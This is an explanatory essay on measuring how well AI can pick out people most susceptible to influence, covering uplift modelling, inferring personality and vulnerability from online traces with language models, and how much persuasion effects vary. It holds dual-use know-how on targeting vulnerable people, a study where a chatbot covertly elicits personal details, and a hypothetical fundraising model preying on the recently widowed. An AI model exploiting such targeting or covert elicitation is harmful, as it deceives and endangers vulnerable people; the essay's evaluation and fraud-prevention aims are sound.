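# Measuring AI ability to identify which people are most susceptible to influence

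## What does it mean to pick out the people who are easiest to influence?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can help someone influence other people by writing a better message or by picking out the people on whom a given message will work. Charities, political campaigns, shops and swindlers picked out such people long before computers could, and statisticians had worked out most of the ideas needed to describe this kind of selection before language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, existed.

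Suppose a charity has 10,000 names on its list, one fixed script and time for 500 phone calls. Choosing which 500 people to call is target selection. If the charity instead kept the audience fixed and rewrote the script to suit each person, that would be tailoring. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide who sees which message, and it can involve target selection, tailoring or both.

Writers use the word "targeting" in conflicting ways. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) uses it only for matching the message, its source or its setting to the person, which excludes choosing an audience and sending everyone in it the same general material. *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2021) uses it for deciding which potential donors should get a small gift with their letter, which is almost exactly what Druckman excludes. An experiment that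 holds the audience fixed and finds that tailored messages beat generic ones therefore does not show whether anyone could have found a better audience. *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), an article on research by Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz, compares the two practices and rates AI as more useful for now in targeting advertisements than in personalising messages, but it offers no measurements.

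### Susceptibility as a treatment effect

Calling someone easy to influence means comparing two outcomes, only one of which will happen. For a person on a charity's call list, let Y be 1 if they give this month and 0 if they don't. Y(1) is the outcome if the charity calls them, and Y(0) is the outcome for the same person if it doesn't. Their susceptibility to the call is the treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0). The same subtraction applies when the outcome is a sum of money or the strength of a belief.

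*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets out this definition, building on Donald Rubin's work, and stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. Susceptibility therefore depends on both the person and the particular attempt. Someone who donates after a call about flood victims may be unmoved by one about a church roof. The definition doesn't settle whether some people are easy to influence across many different messages.

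When the outcome is yes or no, there are only four possible kinds of person. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists the names marketers use for them, and *Unit Selection* (2022) uses the names from causal inference.

| Person | Gives without a call, Y(0) | Gives after a call, Y(1) | Treatment effect | Marketers' name | Causal-inference name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
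| Ruth | 0 | 1 | +1 | Persuadable | Complier |
| Owen | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sure thing | Always-taker |
| Marta | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lost cause | Never-taker |
| Karl | 1 | 0 | −1 | Do-not-disturb | Defier |

Only the call to Ruth gains the charity anything. Owen also gives after his call, and the charity will probably credit the caller, but Owen would have given anyway. Karl was going to give, but the call changed his mind.

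Cagala and colleagues found groups of people like Karl in an experiment with a Catholic fundraiser that writes once a year to church members in a German urban area. They randomly assigned almost 20,000 potential donors to receive either a letter with a gift or a letter alone. The gift led some groups to give more and others to give less.

### Why nobody can observe it

On a real list, the charity can fill in only one of the two outcome columns for each person. Once it has called Ruth, it cannot find out what she would have done without the call. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Unit Selection* gives the example of a customer who buys a car at a discount. The dealer never learns whether the customer would have bought it without the discount.

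Calling Ruth in March and leaving her alone in April may not show how the call affects her giving. Holland allows that trying both conditions in turn works for some objects, such as a light switch, but only on two assumptions: the response must not depend on when the trial takes place, and the earlier trial must not affect the later one. Both are doubtful for a donor. Ruth remembers the March call, and she may already have given what she can spare.

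The other way round the problem gives up on the individual and settles for an average. If a coin toss decides who gets a call, the people called and the people not called differ only by luck, and the gap between their rates of giving estimates the average treatment effect. The same comparison works within a group of similar people. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, write it as

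τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

X is what the persuader knows about people beforehand, such as their age or past gifts. T is 1 for people who got the message and 0 for those who did not, and E is an average. For people with characteristics x, the formula gives the share who acted after getting the message minus the share who acted without it.

This is usually as close as data alone can come to a person's susceptibility, and it is not very close. Suppose that in some group 30% give without a call and 40% give with one. The group may be 10% Ruths, 30% Owens and 60% Martas, but 20% Ruths, 20% Owens, 50% Martas and 10% Karls would produce the same two rates. Watching who gives does not identify the Ruths either. *Counting Defiers* (2024) points out that even if one assumes there are no Karls, a person who acts after the intervention may be a Ruth or an Owen. Narrower groups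 help because their members are more alike, but each group then holds fewer people, so the estimate is noisier. A claim to have found "the most persuadable people" is therefore a claim about groups with a high estimated average effect.

### Likely givers and people the appeal moves

A person's baseline risk is the chance that they would do something without any attempt to influence them. It is called "risk" because the idea comes from settings where the outcome is bad. Baseline risk differs from susceptibility. A charity can predict who will give without ever running an experiment, and may be tempted to call those people first, but they are not necessarily the people a call would influence most. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

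Suppose the list holds 1,000 regular donors, 1,000 lapsed donors and 8,000 strangers. A call raises the share who give from 80% to 82% among regular donors, from 20% to 35% among lapsed donors, and from 1% to 2% among strangers. If the charity makes its 500 calls to regular donors, 410 of them will give, but only 10 because of the call. If it calls lapsed donors instead, 175 will give, 75 of them because of the call. A manager who counts gifts after calls will pick the regular donors, even though calling lapsed donors would bring in 65 more gifts.

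People do reason like this manager. *Donor Retention in Online Crowdfunding Communities* (2015) describes a model that predicts which first-time donors will return to the site DonorsChoose. It proposes concentrating marketing on those likely to return, because the others might be harder and more costly to convince. That may be true, but predicting who will return does not show who would return because of marketing.

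Uplift modelling is the marketing term for predicting the difference a message makes. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, contrast it with the conventional "response" model, which estimates only how likely people who got the message are to buy and uses no control group. In their most striking case, US Bank made money by sending a mailing to all its existing customers. The mailing produced almost no extra sales when sent to the 30% whom a response model ranked highest, because those customers would have bought anyway. An uplift model chose a different 30%, who accounted for 90% of the extra sales from mailing everyone. Radcliffe and Surry developed commercial uplift modelling software, and a case they chose to publish is likely to be flattering.

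Athey and colleagues had less reason to favour either method, and their result is less clear-cut. They studied more than 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. If only a limited number of reminders could be sent, the best policy was to put students with a middling chance of filing first. Choosing the students most likely to file also did well. Choosing those least likely to file did very badly, although this is a common practice and they seem to need reminders most.

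Students with a middling chance of filing might move most because a reminder may multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. If it doubles the odds, a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points, while a student with a 5% chance gains less than five points and a student with a 95% chance gains less than three. A model built on roughly this assumption beat a far more flexible machine-learning estimate of the effects.

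An intervention sometimes does more for people at higher baseline risk. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) compares patients in a home blood-pressure programme with matched patients outside it. After six months, 74.2% of those in the programme had their blood pressure under control, against 69.0% of the others, a difference of 5.2 points. Among patients whose pressure was uncontrolled at the start, the figures were 62.6% and 50.4%, a difference of 12.2 points. Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment, though the gap is large. High baseline risk can therefore go with either a larger or a smaller response to an intervention, and only a comparison with untreated people will show which.

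Some people give to a charity without being called, but hardly anyone sends money to a swindler who never contacted them. Y(0) is therefore close to 0 for everyone on the swindler's list, and the chance that someone pays after a call is roughly the treatment effect. The swindler doesn't waste calls on people like Owen, who would have paid anyway. So a record of who has paid before, which misleads a charity, may serve a swindler quite well.

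### Reading, predicting and choosing

Discussions of AI "finding the persuadable" often conflate three skills. The first is inferring a person's traits, such as from purchases and posts that suggest Ruth is anxious or recently bereaved. The second is predicting who will be influenced by a particular message, which requires knowing how the message's treatment effect varies with such traits. The third is choosing whom to approach on a limited budget.

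A system can be good at reading people's traits but poor at choosing whom to approach, or the reverse, so each ability needs its own kind of score. Measuring anxiety accurately doesn't help the charity if anxious people respond to the call the same way everyone else does. A system can also choose well with little information about traits. Cagala and colleagues found that their fundraiser could get the full benefit of targeting past donors using only knowledge of who had given before and public map data about the neighbourhood.

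Choosing whom to target depends on costs as well as predicted effects. The German fundraiser's gifts cost money, so they were worth sending only to people whose extra donations would exceed the expense. Among past donors, choosing by that rule raised donations net of costs by 13.8% compared with sending everyone a gift, and by 14.3% compared with sending none. Among people who had never given, the best choice was to send no gifts.

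To choose well, the charity needs the right 500 people near the top of the ranking, but it doesn't need to know the exact size of each effect. Athey and colleagues thought their estimates of individual effects were noisy and unlikely to be well calibrated, meaning that the predicted sizes would not match the real ones. Their preferred policy still captured around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone while reminding only half the students, compared with about 50% for a random half.

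### Susceptible, vulnerable, capable, inclined

Susceptibility is also easy to confuse with vulnerability, a condition or circumstance, such as distress or debt, that makes a person easier to exploit or more badly hurt by exploitation. The two overlap, but ranking people by susceptibility does not rank them by how much harm they would suffer. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) lists risk factors for fraud identified in earlier studies, which include overconfidence about one's financial knowledge as well as depression and cognitive decline. A wealthy, overconfident investor may be highly susceptible to a false investment scheme but able to absorb the loss. A person deep in debt may have nothing to send, and so show a treatment effect of zero, yet would suffer badly from losing even a little. In a study of lower-income households, RUSI (2026),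 a British security think tank, found that even small frauds caused disproportionate hardship to people with little money in reserve.

Tests of AI systems also need to distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when asked or trained to, from propensity, which is what it tends to do without being told. To test capability, an evaluator could give a model the 10,000 names with their giving histories, ask for the best 500, and check the answer against a randomised trial. To test propensity, the evaluator could give the same model the charity's telephone line, instruct it to raise as much as it can, and watch whether it starts to concentrate on the recently widowed. A model may decline to rank people even if it could do so well, and one that ranks them badly may still come to focus on people who seem lonely, and do harm without raising much money.

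### Who makes such predictions

Most users of these predictions so far have been sellers, fundraisers and public bodies that send reminders, but people who want to protect others need them too. Dong and Wu's *Profiling Fraud Victims Through Bank Transaction Data* uses data from the British bank NatWest to study whether transactions can help to profile fraud victims and give early warning. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Powered Scams Force Banks Into Real-Time Fraud Defense*, the payments company Block warns customers only at moments of elevated risk, because people who see warnings all the time click through them.

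A broad warning may achieve little. Jensen and colleagues studied a message that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent through its online portal to clients over 40, and found no significant effect on fraud. In Western Australia, the police and the consumer protection agency target their warnings more narrowly by looking for suspicious money transfers to certain African countries and writing to the senders. WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird* reports that about six in ten stop sending money after the first letter. That figure measures only what happens when people are sent a letter, Y(1). Some of them would have stopped without one because they ran out of money or saw through the fraud, and the account mentions no control group.

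Jensen and colleagues describe a 2003 trial by the AARP Foundation in which volunteers telephoned 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. The volunteers randomly either warned them about telemarketing fraud or asked them about television programmes. Within five days, each person received a second call with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had heard the warning were significantly less likely to fall for it. The trial included nobody from outside this at-risk group, so it cannot show whether the warning worked better on these people than on others.

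## How well can software read personality and vulnerability from what people leave online?

A swindler looking for victims and a bank trying to warn them both know little about most of the people they could contact. Digital footprints, the records people leave online, such as likes, posts, purchases and chat logs, can provide some of the missing information. Software infers sex and location from these records well, personality only moderately well, and the conditions that make someone vulnerable rather poorly so far. Inferring a trait accurately does not show that the trait predicts who will respond to a message.

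### From a table of Likes to a personality score

The best-known early system used Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, a band or a product. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that let people take psychological tests and see their results.

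The researchers began with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held a 1 if the person had clicked that Like and a 0 if not. An invented corner of such a table might look like this:

| | Salvador Dalí | Meditation | Harley Davidson | Curly Fries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average volunteer had 170 Likes, so about 997 of every 1,000 cells held a zero. A formula with a separate weight for every Like would have had almost as many weights as there were people, and would have fit many coincidences in the data.

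The researchers therefore compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a standard technique for finding groups of columns, in this case Likes, that tend to occur together. Each group becomes a "component", and each person gets a score on it. Someone who likes Dalí and someone who likes meditation can get similar scores even if they share no Likes, as long as enough other people like both. Kosinski and colleagues kept the top 100 components, so 100 scores replaced each person's row of 55,814 entries.

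The last step was regression. For a trait with a numerical score, such as openness, the formula was

openness = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a person's component scores. The computer chose α and the βs to bring the formula as close as possible to the scores that volunteers had got on a questionnaire. For yes/no attributes the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability. They fitted each formula on nine-tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, then rotated the tenths, so that nobody's own answers helped to predict them.

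The questionnaire covered the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The table below gives some of the results, as correlations for numerical traits and as areas under the curve (AUC) for yes/no attributes. The two measures are on different scales.

| Attribute | Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | AUC | 0.95 |
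| Male or female | AUC | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | AUC | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC | 0.85 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | AUC | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents stayed together until the person was 21 | AUC | 0.60 |
| Age | Correlation | 0.75 |
| Openness | Correlation | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | Correlation | 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Correlation | 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlation | 0.17 |

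Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, and liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

The attributes nearest to vulnerability, such as unhappiness, substance use and a broken family, were among the hardest to predict. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction is hard to predict because people's answers vary with their mood, while their Likes accumulate over years. For the same reason, Likes would be better at revealing traits that change slowly than a recent bereavement or job loss.

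Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions from Facebook Likes with ratings by people's Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-question personality test. The predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

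These figures made the method famous, but the comparison slightly favored the computer. The researchers had fitted its formula to self-ratings, which were also the standard for judging it, whereas the friends only answered ten questions. The longer test probably helped as well. Kosinski and colleagues had used 20 questions, and people who took that test twice got openness scores that correlated at only 0.50. With that much noise in the scores, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.50.

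Averages over many studies are lower. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, with better accuracy where researchers combined several kinds of footprint or added demographic facts. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) pooled 534 results from 42 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30. It also pooled studies of human judges, whose average correlations ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The humans and the computers judged different people from different information, so this comparison is no fairer than the Facebook one, but it doesn't support the idea that computers generally read personality better than people do.

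### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when either score exactly predicts the other. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two scores have in common. *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means 16%, and by the same calculation 0.30 means 9%.

Predictions that correlate with a trait at 0.3 or 0.4 do very little to narrow the range of likely scores for one person. Take a trait scored like IQ, with an average of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and scores that follow a bell curve. With no information about Ruth, we can be 95% sure that her score is between 71 and 129. If software whose predictions correlate with the trait at 0.4 ranks her above 84% of people, the best estimate of her score rises to 106, but the 95% range is still 79 to 133. At a correlation of 0.3, the estimate is 104.5 and the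 range is wider.

The result is similar when the software compares two people. If it rates Ruth as more anxious than Owen, it will be right about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and 63% at 0.4, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Imprecise predictions can still help someone choose people from a long list. Suppose someone has a million names and wants 10,000 people from the most anxious tenth of the population. Picking names at random would find about 1,000 of them. Picking the people with the highest predicted anxiety would find about 3,100 if predicted and actual anxiety correlate at 0.3, and about 4,100 if they correlate at 0.4. Most of the people picked would still fall outside the most anxious tenth. A doctor or an employer should not accept that error rate, but someone sending messages that cost little to send can.

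A ranking can be useful even when every score is wrong, for instance because the software rates everyone one point too high. A correlation does not reveal that kind of error, so *From direct scoring to cue integration*, an article on reading personality from spoken descriptions of pictures, recommends that researchers report the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has an attribute than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so 0.60 is a poor result, even though a correlation of 0.60 would be excellent.

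The AUC also depends on which groups the researcher compares. Software that correlates with extraversion at 0.3 would have an AUC of about 0.64 at telling the more extraverted half of the population from the other half. The same software would have an AUC of about 0.78 at telling the most extraverted tenth from the least extraverted tenth, because that comparison leaves out the people in the middle, who are harder to classify. Several of Kosinski and colleagues' comparisons left out people who fell between or outside the two groups. Their comparison of African American and white users, for instance, excluded the 13% in neither group.

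The AUC also doesn't account for how rare an attribute is. Kosinski and colleagues labelled 4.3% of the men as gay and reported that the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88% of cases. Each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man. Among a million men with the same proportion, 43,000 would be gay, but only about 17,000 of the 43,000 men with the highest scores would be gay (again assuming bell-shaped scores). This AUC of 0.88 is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.32. It can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.40 for extraversion, so the two figures don't show that software reads orientation twice as well.

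### Language models that need no examples

Regression on Likes requires thousands of people who have both shared their data and filled in a questionnaire, whereas a language model needs only the text and a request. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates of each of 1,000 myPersonality users and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. The ratings correlated with the users' own scores at 0.29 on average, and 20 updates per user were enough for most of that accuracy. Models trained specifically for this task on similar text had reached about 0.37. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were cheaper and more convenient, since anyone with an account could now do roughly what had taken a research group and a large dataset.

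In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income, from 520 public Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It got sex right in 97.8% of cases, location in 86.2% and income in 62.5%. In one example, a user complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers estimate that the models did the work 240 times as fast as human readers, at a hundredth of the cost.

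The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with Staab and colleagues, who labeled the same profiles themselves with the help of search engines and the names of the forums. They tested the models only on labels they were at least "quite certain" of, which left 1,066, or about two per profile out of a possible eight. It is unknown how often GPT-4 would be right about the other six or so attributes per profile, for which they had found no answer they trusted.

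GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time after the researchers used a commercial tool to delete places, dates, ages and similar details from the comments. A chatbot can also ask for missing information, which is not possible with a table of Likes. To test this, the researchers gave a chatbot hidden instructions to learn where users lived, their age and their sex through friendly conversation, and 59% of its guesses were correct. The users were other copies of GPT-4 playing invented people, with instructions not to reveal these details, so the figure for real people could be higher or lower.

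Later tests on personality have not shown steady progress. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. It compared the models' ratings with a questionnaire from the same session. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait got above 0.15 in the main comparison. One model gave almost the same scores each time it was run three times, so getting the same result twice does not show that the result is accurate.

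In October 2026, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* reported testing a newer model, GPT-5 mini, also on 518 interviews. The correlations were close to useless, ranging from −0.09 to 0.16.

Other researchers have done much better with diaries and other short personal accounts. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, published in July 2026, reports that language models rated symptoms of mental illness from a few minutes of spoken diary, without training for the task. Their ratings correlated with people's own reports at 0.42 on average, while ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians usually correlate at 0.43 to 0.45. The models' ratings also tracked changes from day to day, which is hardly possible with Likes. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended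 text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, similarly used commercial models to rate personality from short accounts in people's own words. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that these ratings also predicted people's stress and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

Models did much better with diaries than with interviews, and the questionnaire may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues used one with only ten questions, two for each trait, which gave the models an imprecise measure to predict. Both interview tests also used fairly small or cheap models, so it is unclear how well the strongest models of 2026 would do with the same transcripts. But the material probably matters most. *From direct scoring to cue integration* argues that diaries, social media posts and interviews are not interchangeable, because each invites people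 to talk about different things. Training can also help. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier model, trained on more than three million job interview transcripts, whose predictions correlated with personality traits at 0.37 on average.

People who record a diary for psychologists know they should talk about themselves. Most of what people leave online isn't deliberate self-description, so 0.42 is more likely an upper limit for ordinary posts than a typical result.

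### Chat logs and signs of distress

Chatbot conversations are more like a diary than most digital footprints are. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected ChatGPT histories, with consent, from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. They counted about 50,000 messages that touched on the user's mental state, personality or mood, about 25,000 on wealth or salary, and about 6,000 on mental health.

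Someone who can read a person's messages to a chatbot may not need to infer that the person is vulnerable. A user who types that the rent is overdue and that there is nobody to ask for help has already disclosed what a swindler wants to know. The company that runs the chatbot has this information, and so does anyone who obtains the logs.

Detecting a condition is much harder when people may not mention it. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression. People with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness, relationships and mental health, often late at night. They also used "I", "me" and absolute words more. Despite these differences, a model that used language to predict who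 had such symptoms reached an AUC of only 0.591, which means that, given one person with symptoms and one without, it would pick the right one 59% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues judge this insufficient for screening.

That result is compatible with the one from the diaries, because many people with depression use a chatbot mainly for things like recipes and spreadsheets, and many people without depression mention it when they have a bad night.

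Researchers have studied money trouble less than income, which is only a rough proxy for it. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. Among 212 Indian users in Zaman and Garimella's study, income and voting preference were the hardest to infer, and Google searches predicted income better than chat logs did. Neither study measured debt, and a person on a good salary can still badly need money. None of the studies here tested whether software can detect cognitive decline, a known risk factor for falling victim to fraud.

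Another approach is to rate how vulnerable a person appears, without trying to infer a hidden condition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does this for real conversations with chatbots. Under its written guidelines, the rater weighs distress, ability to function and support from others across the whole conversation, rates users under 18 as more vulnerable, and does not treat typing errors as a sign of distress. The last rule is sensible because many people type carelessly on a phone. But these ratings can only reflect what shows in the text. They will miss someone who is too ashamed to mention their debts, even though that person may be a swindler's preferred target.

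### Doubtful answer keys and uneven errors

Nearly all the personality figures above measure agreement with what people say about themselves. If a person wrongly believes they are calm, software that correctly detects their anxiety is scored as wrong. Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing the computer's judgments against outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments predicted these outcomes better than other people's judgments did, and predicted some of them better than the volunteers' own ratings. In those cases the software picked up something real that the questionnaire missed, so the correlations may understate what it can do.

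The samples probably bias the results in the other direction. Kosinski, Youyou, Peters and their colleagues all used data from myPersonality, whose users chose to take a personality test for fun and then share their data. The average age was about 25 and more than 60% were women in the samples used by Kosinski and colleagues and by Peters and Matz. Peters and Matz also included only people with at least 200 status updates. Software that works on young people who post a lot may do much worse on a pensioner with a nearly empty profile.

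Accuracy varies within the samples too. The ratings that Peters and Matz got from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were further off for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Women scored higher than men for neuroticism on the questionnaire, but the models rated the two sexes about equally, so a list of the most neurotic users based on these ratings would contain too many men. But the models ranked people about as accurately among men as among women, and adjusting for sex hardly changed the overall correlations.

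Zaman and Garimella asked Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model well behind the best of 2026, to infer the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from their messages. They first removed every message in which a user explicitly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They scored the model from 0 to 1, combining the share of each group's members it found with how often it was right when it assigned someone to that group. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. For half the users whose gender or country it settled on correctly, the model needed only the first 5% of their message history.

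Accuracy varied widely between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It also identified only 53% of the Pakistanis, and placed many of the others in the United States or Britain. When the researchers read 600 of the model's written explanations, they found four recurring stereotypes: that people who ask technical questions are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people fluent in English are American, and that people with up-to-date interests are young. A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but these stereotypes closely match the mistakes it made.

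Zaman and Garimella observe that this affects privacy in two ways, because people who match the stereotype are exposed and people who don't are mistaken for someone else. It also matters for target selection. Age is one of the first things that both fraudsters and those who warn against them might look for, and the model put all 59 people in the sample aged 45 or over in a younger bracket.

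## How much do people differ in how easily they are influenced?

Choosing whom to send a message to increases its influence only if the message affects some people more than others, and only to the extent that someone can predict who they are. This variation in treatment effects is called heterogeneity, and researchers disagree about how large it is.

### What a ranking can gain

Suppose a persuader gives everyone on a list a score and approaches only the fraction q with the highest scores. If scores and effects follow bell curves (strictly, a joint normal distribution), the mean effect among the people approached is

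average effect + ρ · σ · φ(z) / q

The average effect is the average over the whole list. σ is the standard deviation of the effects, and ρ is the correlation between people's scores and their true effects. z is the cut-off score for selection, measured in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

The formula combines two facts. Someone whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has an expected effect ρσ above the average. People above the cut-off have scores that average φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z)/q is 1.755.

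If a charity's calls raise people's chance of giving by 3 percentage points on average, calling 1,000 of the 10,000 people on its list at random brings in about 30 extra gifts. If ρ is 0.2 and σ is 4 points, calling the 1,000 top-ranked people instead raises the average effect by 0.2 × 4 × 1.755 = 1.4 points, which brings the total to about 44 extra gifts. If σ is only 1 point, the same ranking adds 0.35 points, or three or four gifts.

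| Correlation of score with true effect (ρ) | Gain if σ = 1 point | Gain if σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.12 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.2 | 0.35 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 (a perfect ranking) | 1.8 points | 7.0 points |

The row for 0.07 matters because persuaders seldom have a direct measure of susceptibility. They may have to infer a trait from someone's digital footprint and hope that it correlates with susceptibility. Suppose the software's estimate correlates with the trait at 0.35, which is typical for personality, and the trait correlates with the treatment effect at 0.2. Then ρ is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, and at σ = 4 the gain falls from 1.4 points to 0.5.

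Multiplying the correlations assumes that the footprint is related to susceptibility only through that one trait. A system trained directly on how people responded to earlier messages could pick up other clues, so 0.07 is not an upper limit for every method.

Choosing the top 1% instead of the top 10% increases the gain by only about half. φ(z)/q rises from 1.755 to about 2.67, so the gain in the charity's better case (ρ = 0.2, σ = 4) rises from 1.4 points to 2.1. The formula also assumes that people's responses follow a bell curve. If a few people respond very strongly and everyone else ignores the message, a good ranking could produce a much larger gain than the formula predicts.

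### How large the spread is

No one can observe σ directly, because trials measure only average effects for groups. But a persuader can exploit only the differences that a score predicts, which the formula represents as ρσ. A trial can estimate this product by comparing treated and untreated people at each level of the score.

*Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (Aral and Walker, 2012) reports a large experiment on Facebook, using an app for sharing opinions about films. When someone used the app, for instance to rate a film, it notified a random selection of their friends and told them how to install it. Over 44 days, the app sent 41,686 notifications to friends of its 7,730 users. Those users had 1.3 million friends in total, 976 of whom installed the app. Because the notified friends were chosen at random, the researchers could separate installations caused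 by a notification from those that would have happened anyway.

People differed considerably in how susceptible they were to notifications. Engaged people were 53% more susceptible than single people, and women were 12% less susceptible than men. Users over 31 were 18% less susceptible than users who gave no age. Married people were the least susceptible of all, yet they seemed somewhat more likely to install the app unprompted than people who gave no relationship status. A marketer who looked only at who installed the app might therefore have targeted the people least influenced by notifications.

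However, these percentages are relative to a very low installation rate. Even if all 976 installations had followed a notification, that would be about two installations per hundred notifications, so a 53% advantage adds roughly one percentage point. The advantage may still matter to someone who pays for each message, because a group that responds about 50% more often cuts the cost of each installation by about a third.

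The effects of political advertising vary less. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then surveyed them. The average campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

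Coppock and colleagues then tested whether the advertisements worked better on some people than on others. Independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans, and people in battleground states changed their views about as much as people elsewhere. Democrats responded more favorably to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no similar preference for pro-Republican ones.

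The effects varied by advertisement, party and type of state, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points on the rating scale and 2 percentage points on voting intention. Those figures are small, but so are the average effects. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.2, the formula gives a gain of 0.7 percentage points among the top 10%. Targeting them would double the advertising's average effect on voting, but would add less than one vote per hundred people.

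Even that calculation overstates what the consultant could achieve, because the 2 points include differences between advertisements, which don't help in choosing an audience for a single advertisement. The 2 points may also be partly noise. If the effects on voting did not really vary, differences at least this large would still turn up about 10% of the time. The original article gave that figure as 96% because of a misplaced decimal point, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects. The same test gives a probability of 0.02% for candidates' ratings, so the variation in those effects is probably real.

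Coppock and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of advertisements does not vary greatly from person to person. Their design supports only the narrower claim that it does not vary greatly by party or type of state. They did not measure personality, interest in politics or need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), and they acknowledge that such traits might matter. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital platforms generally concentrates on average effects and neglects differences between the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but affected particular subgroups differently.

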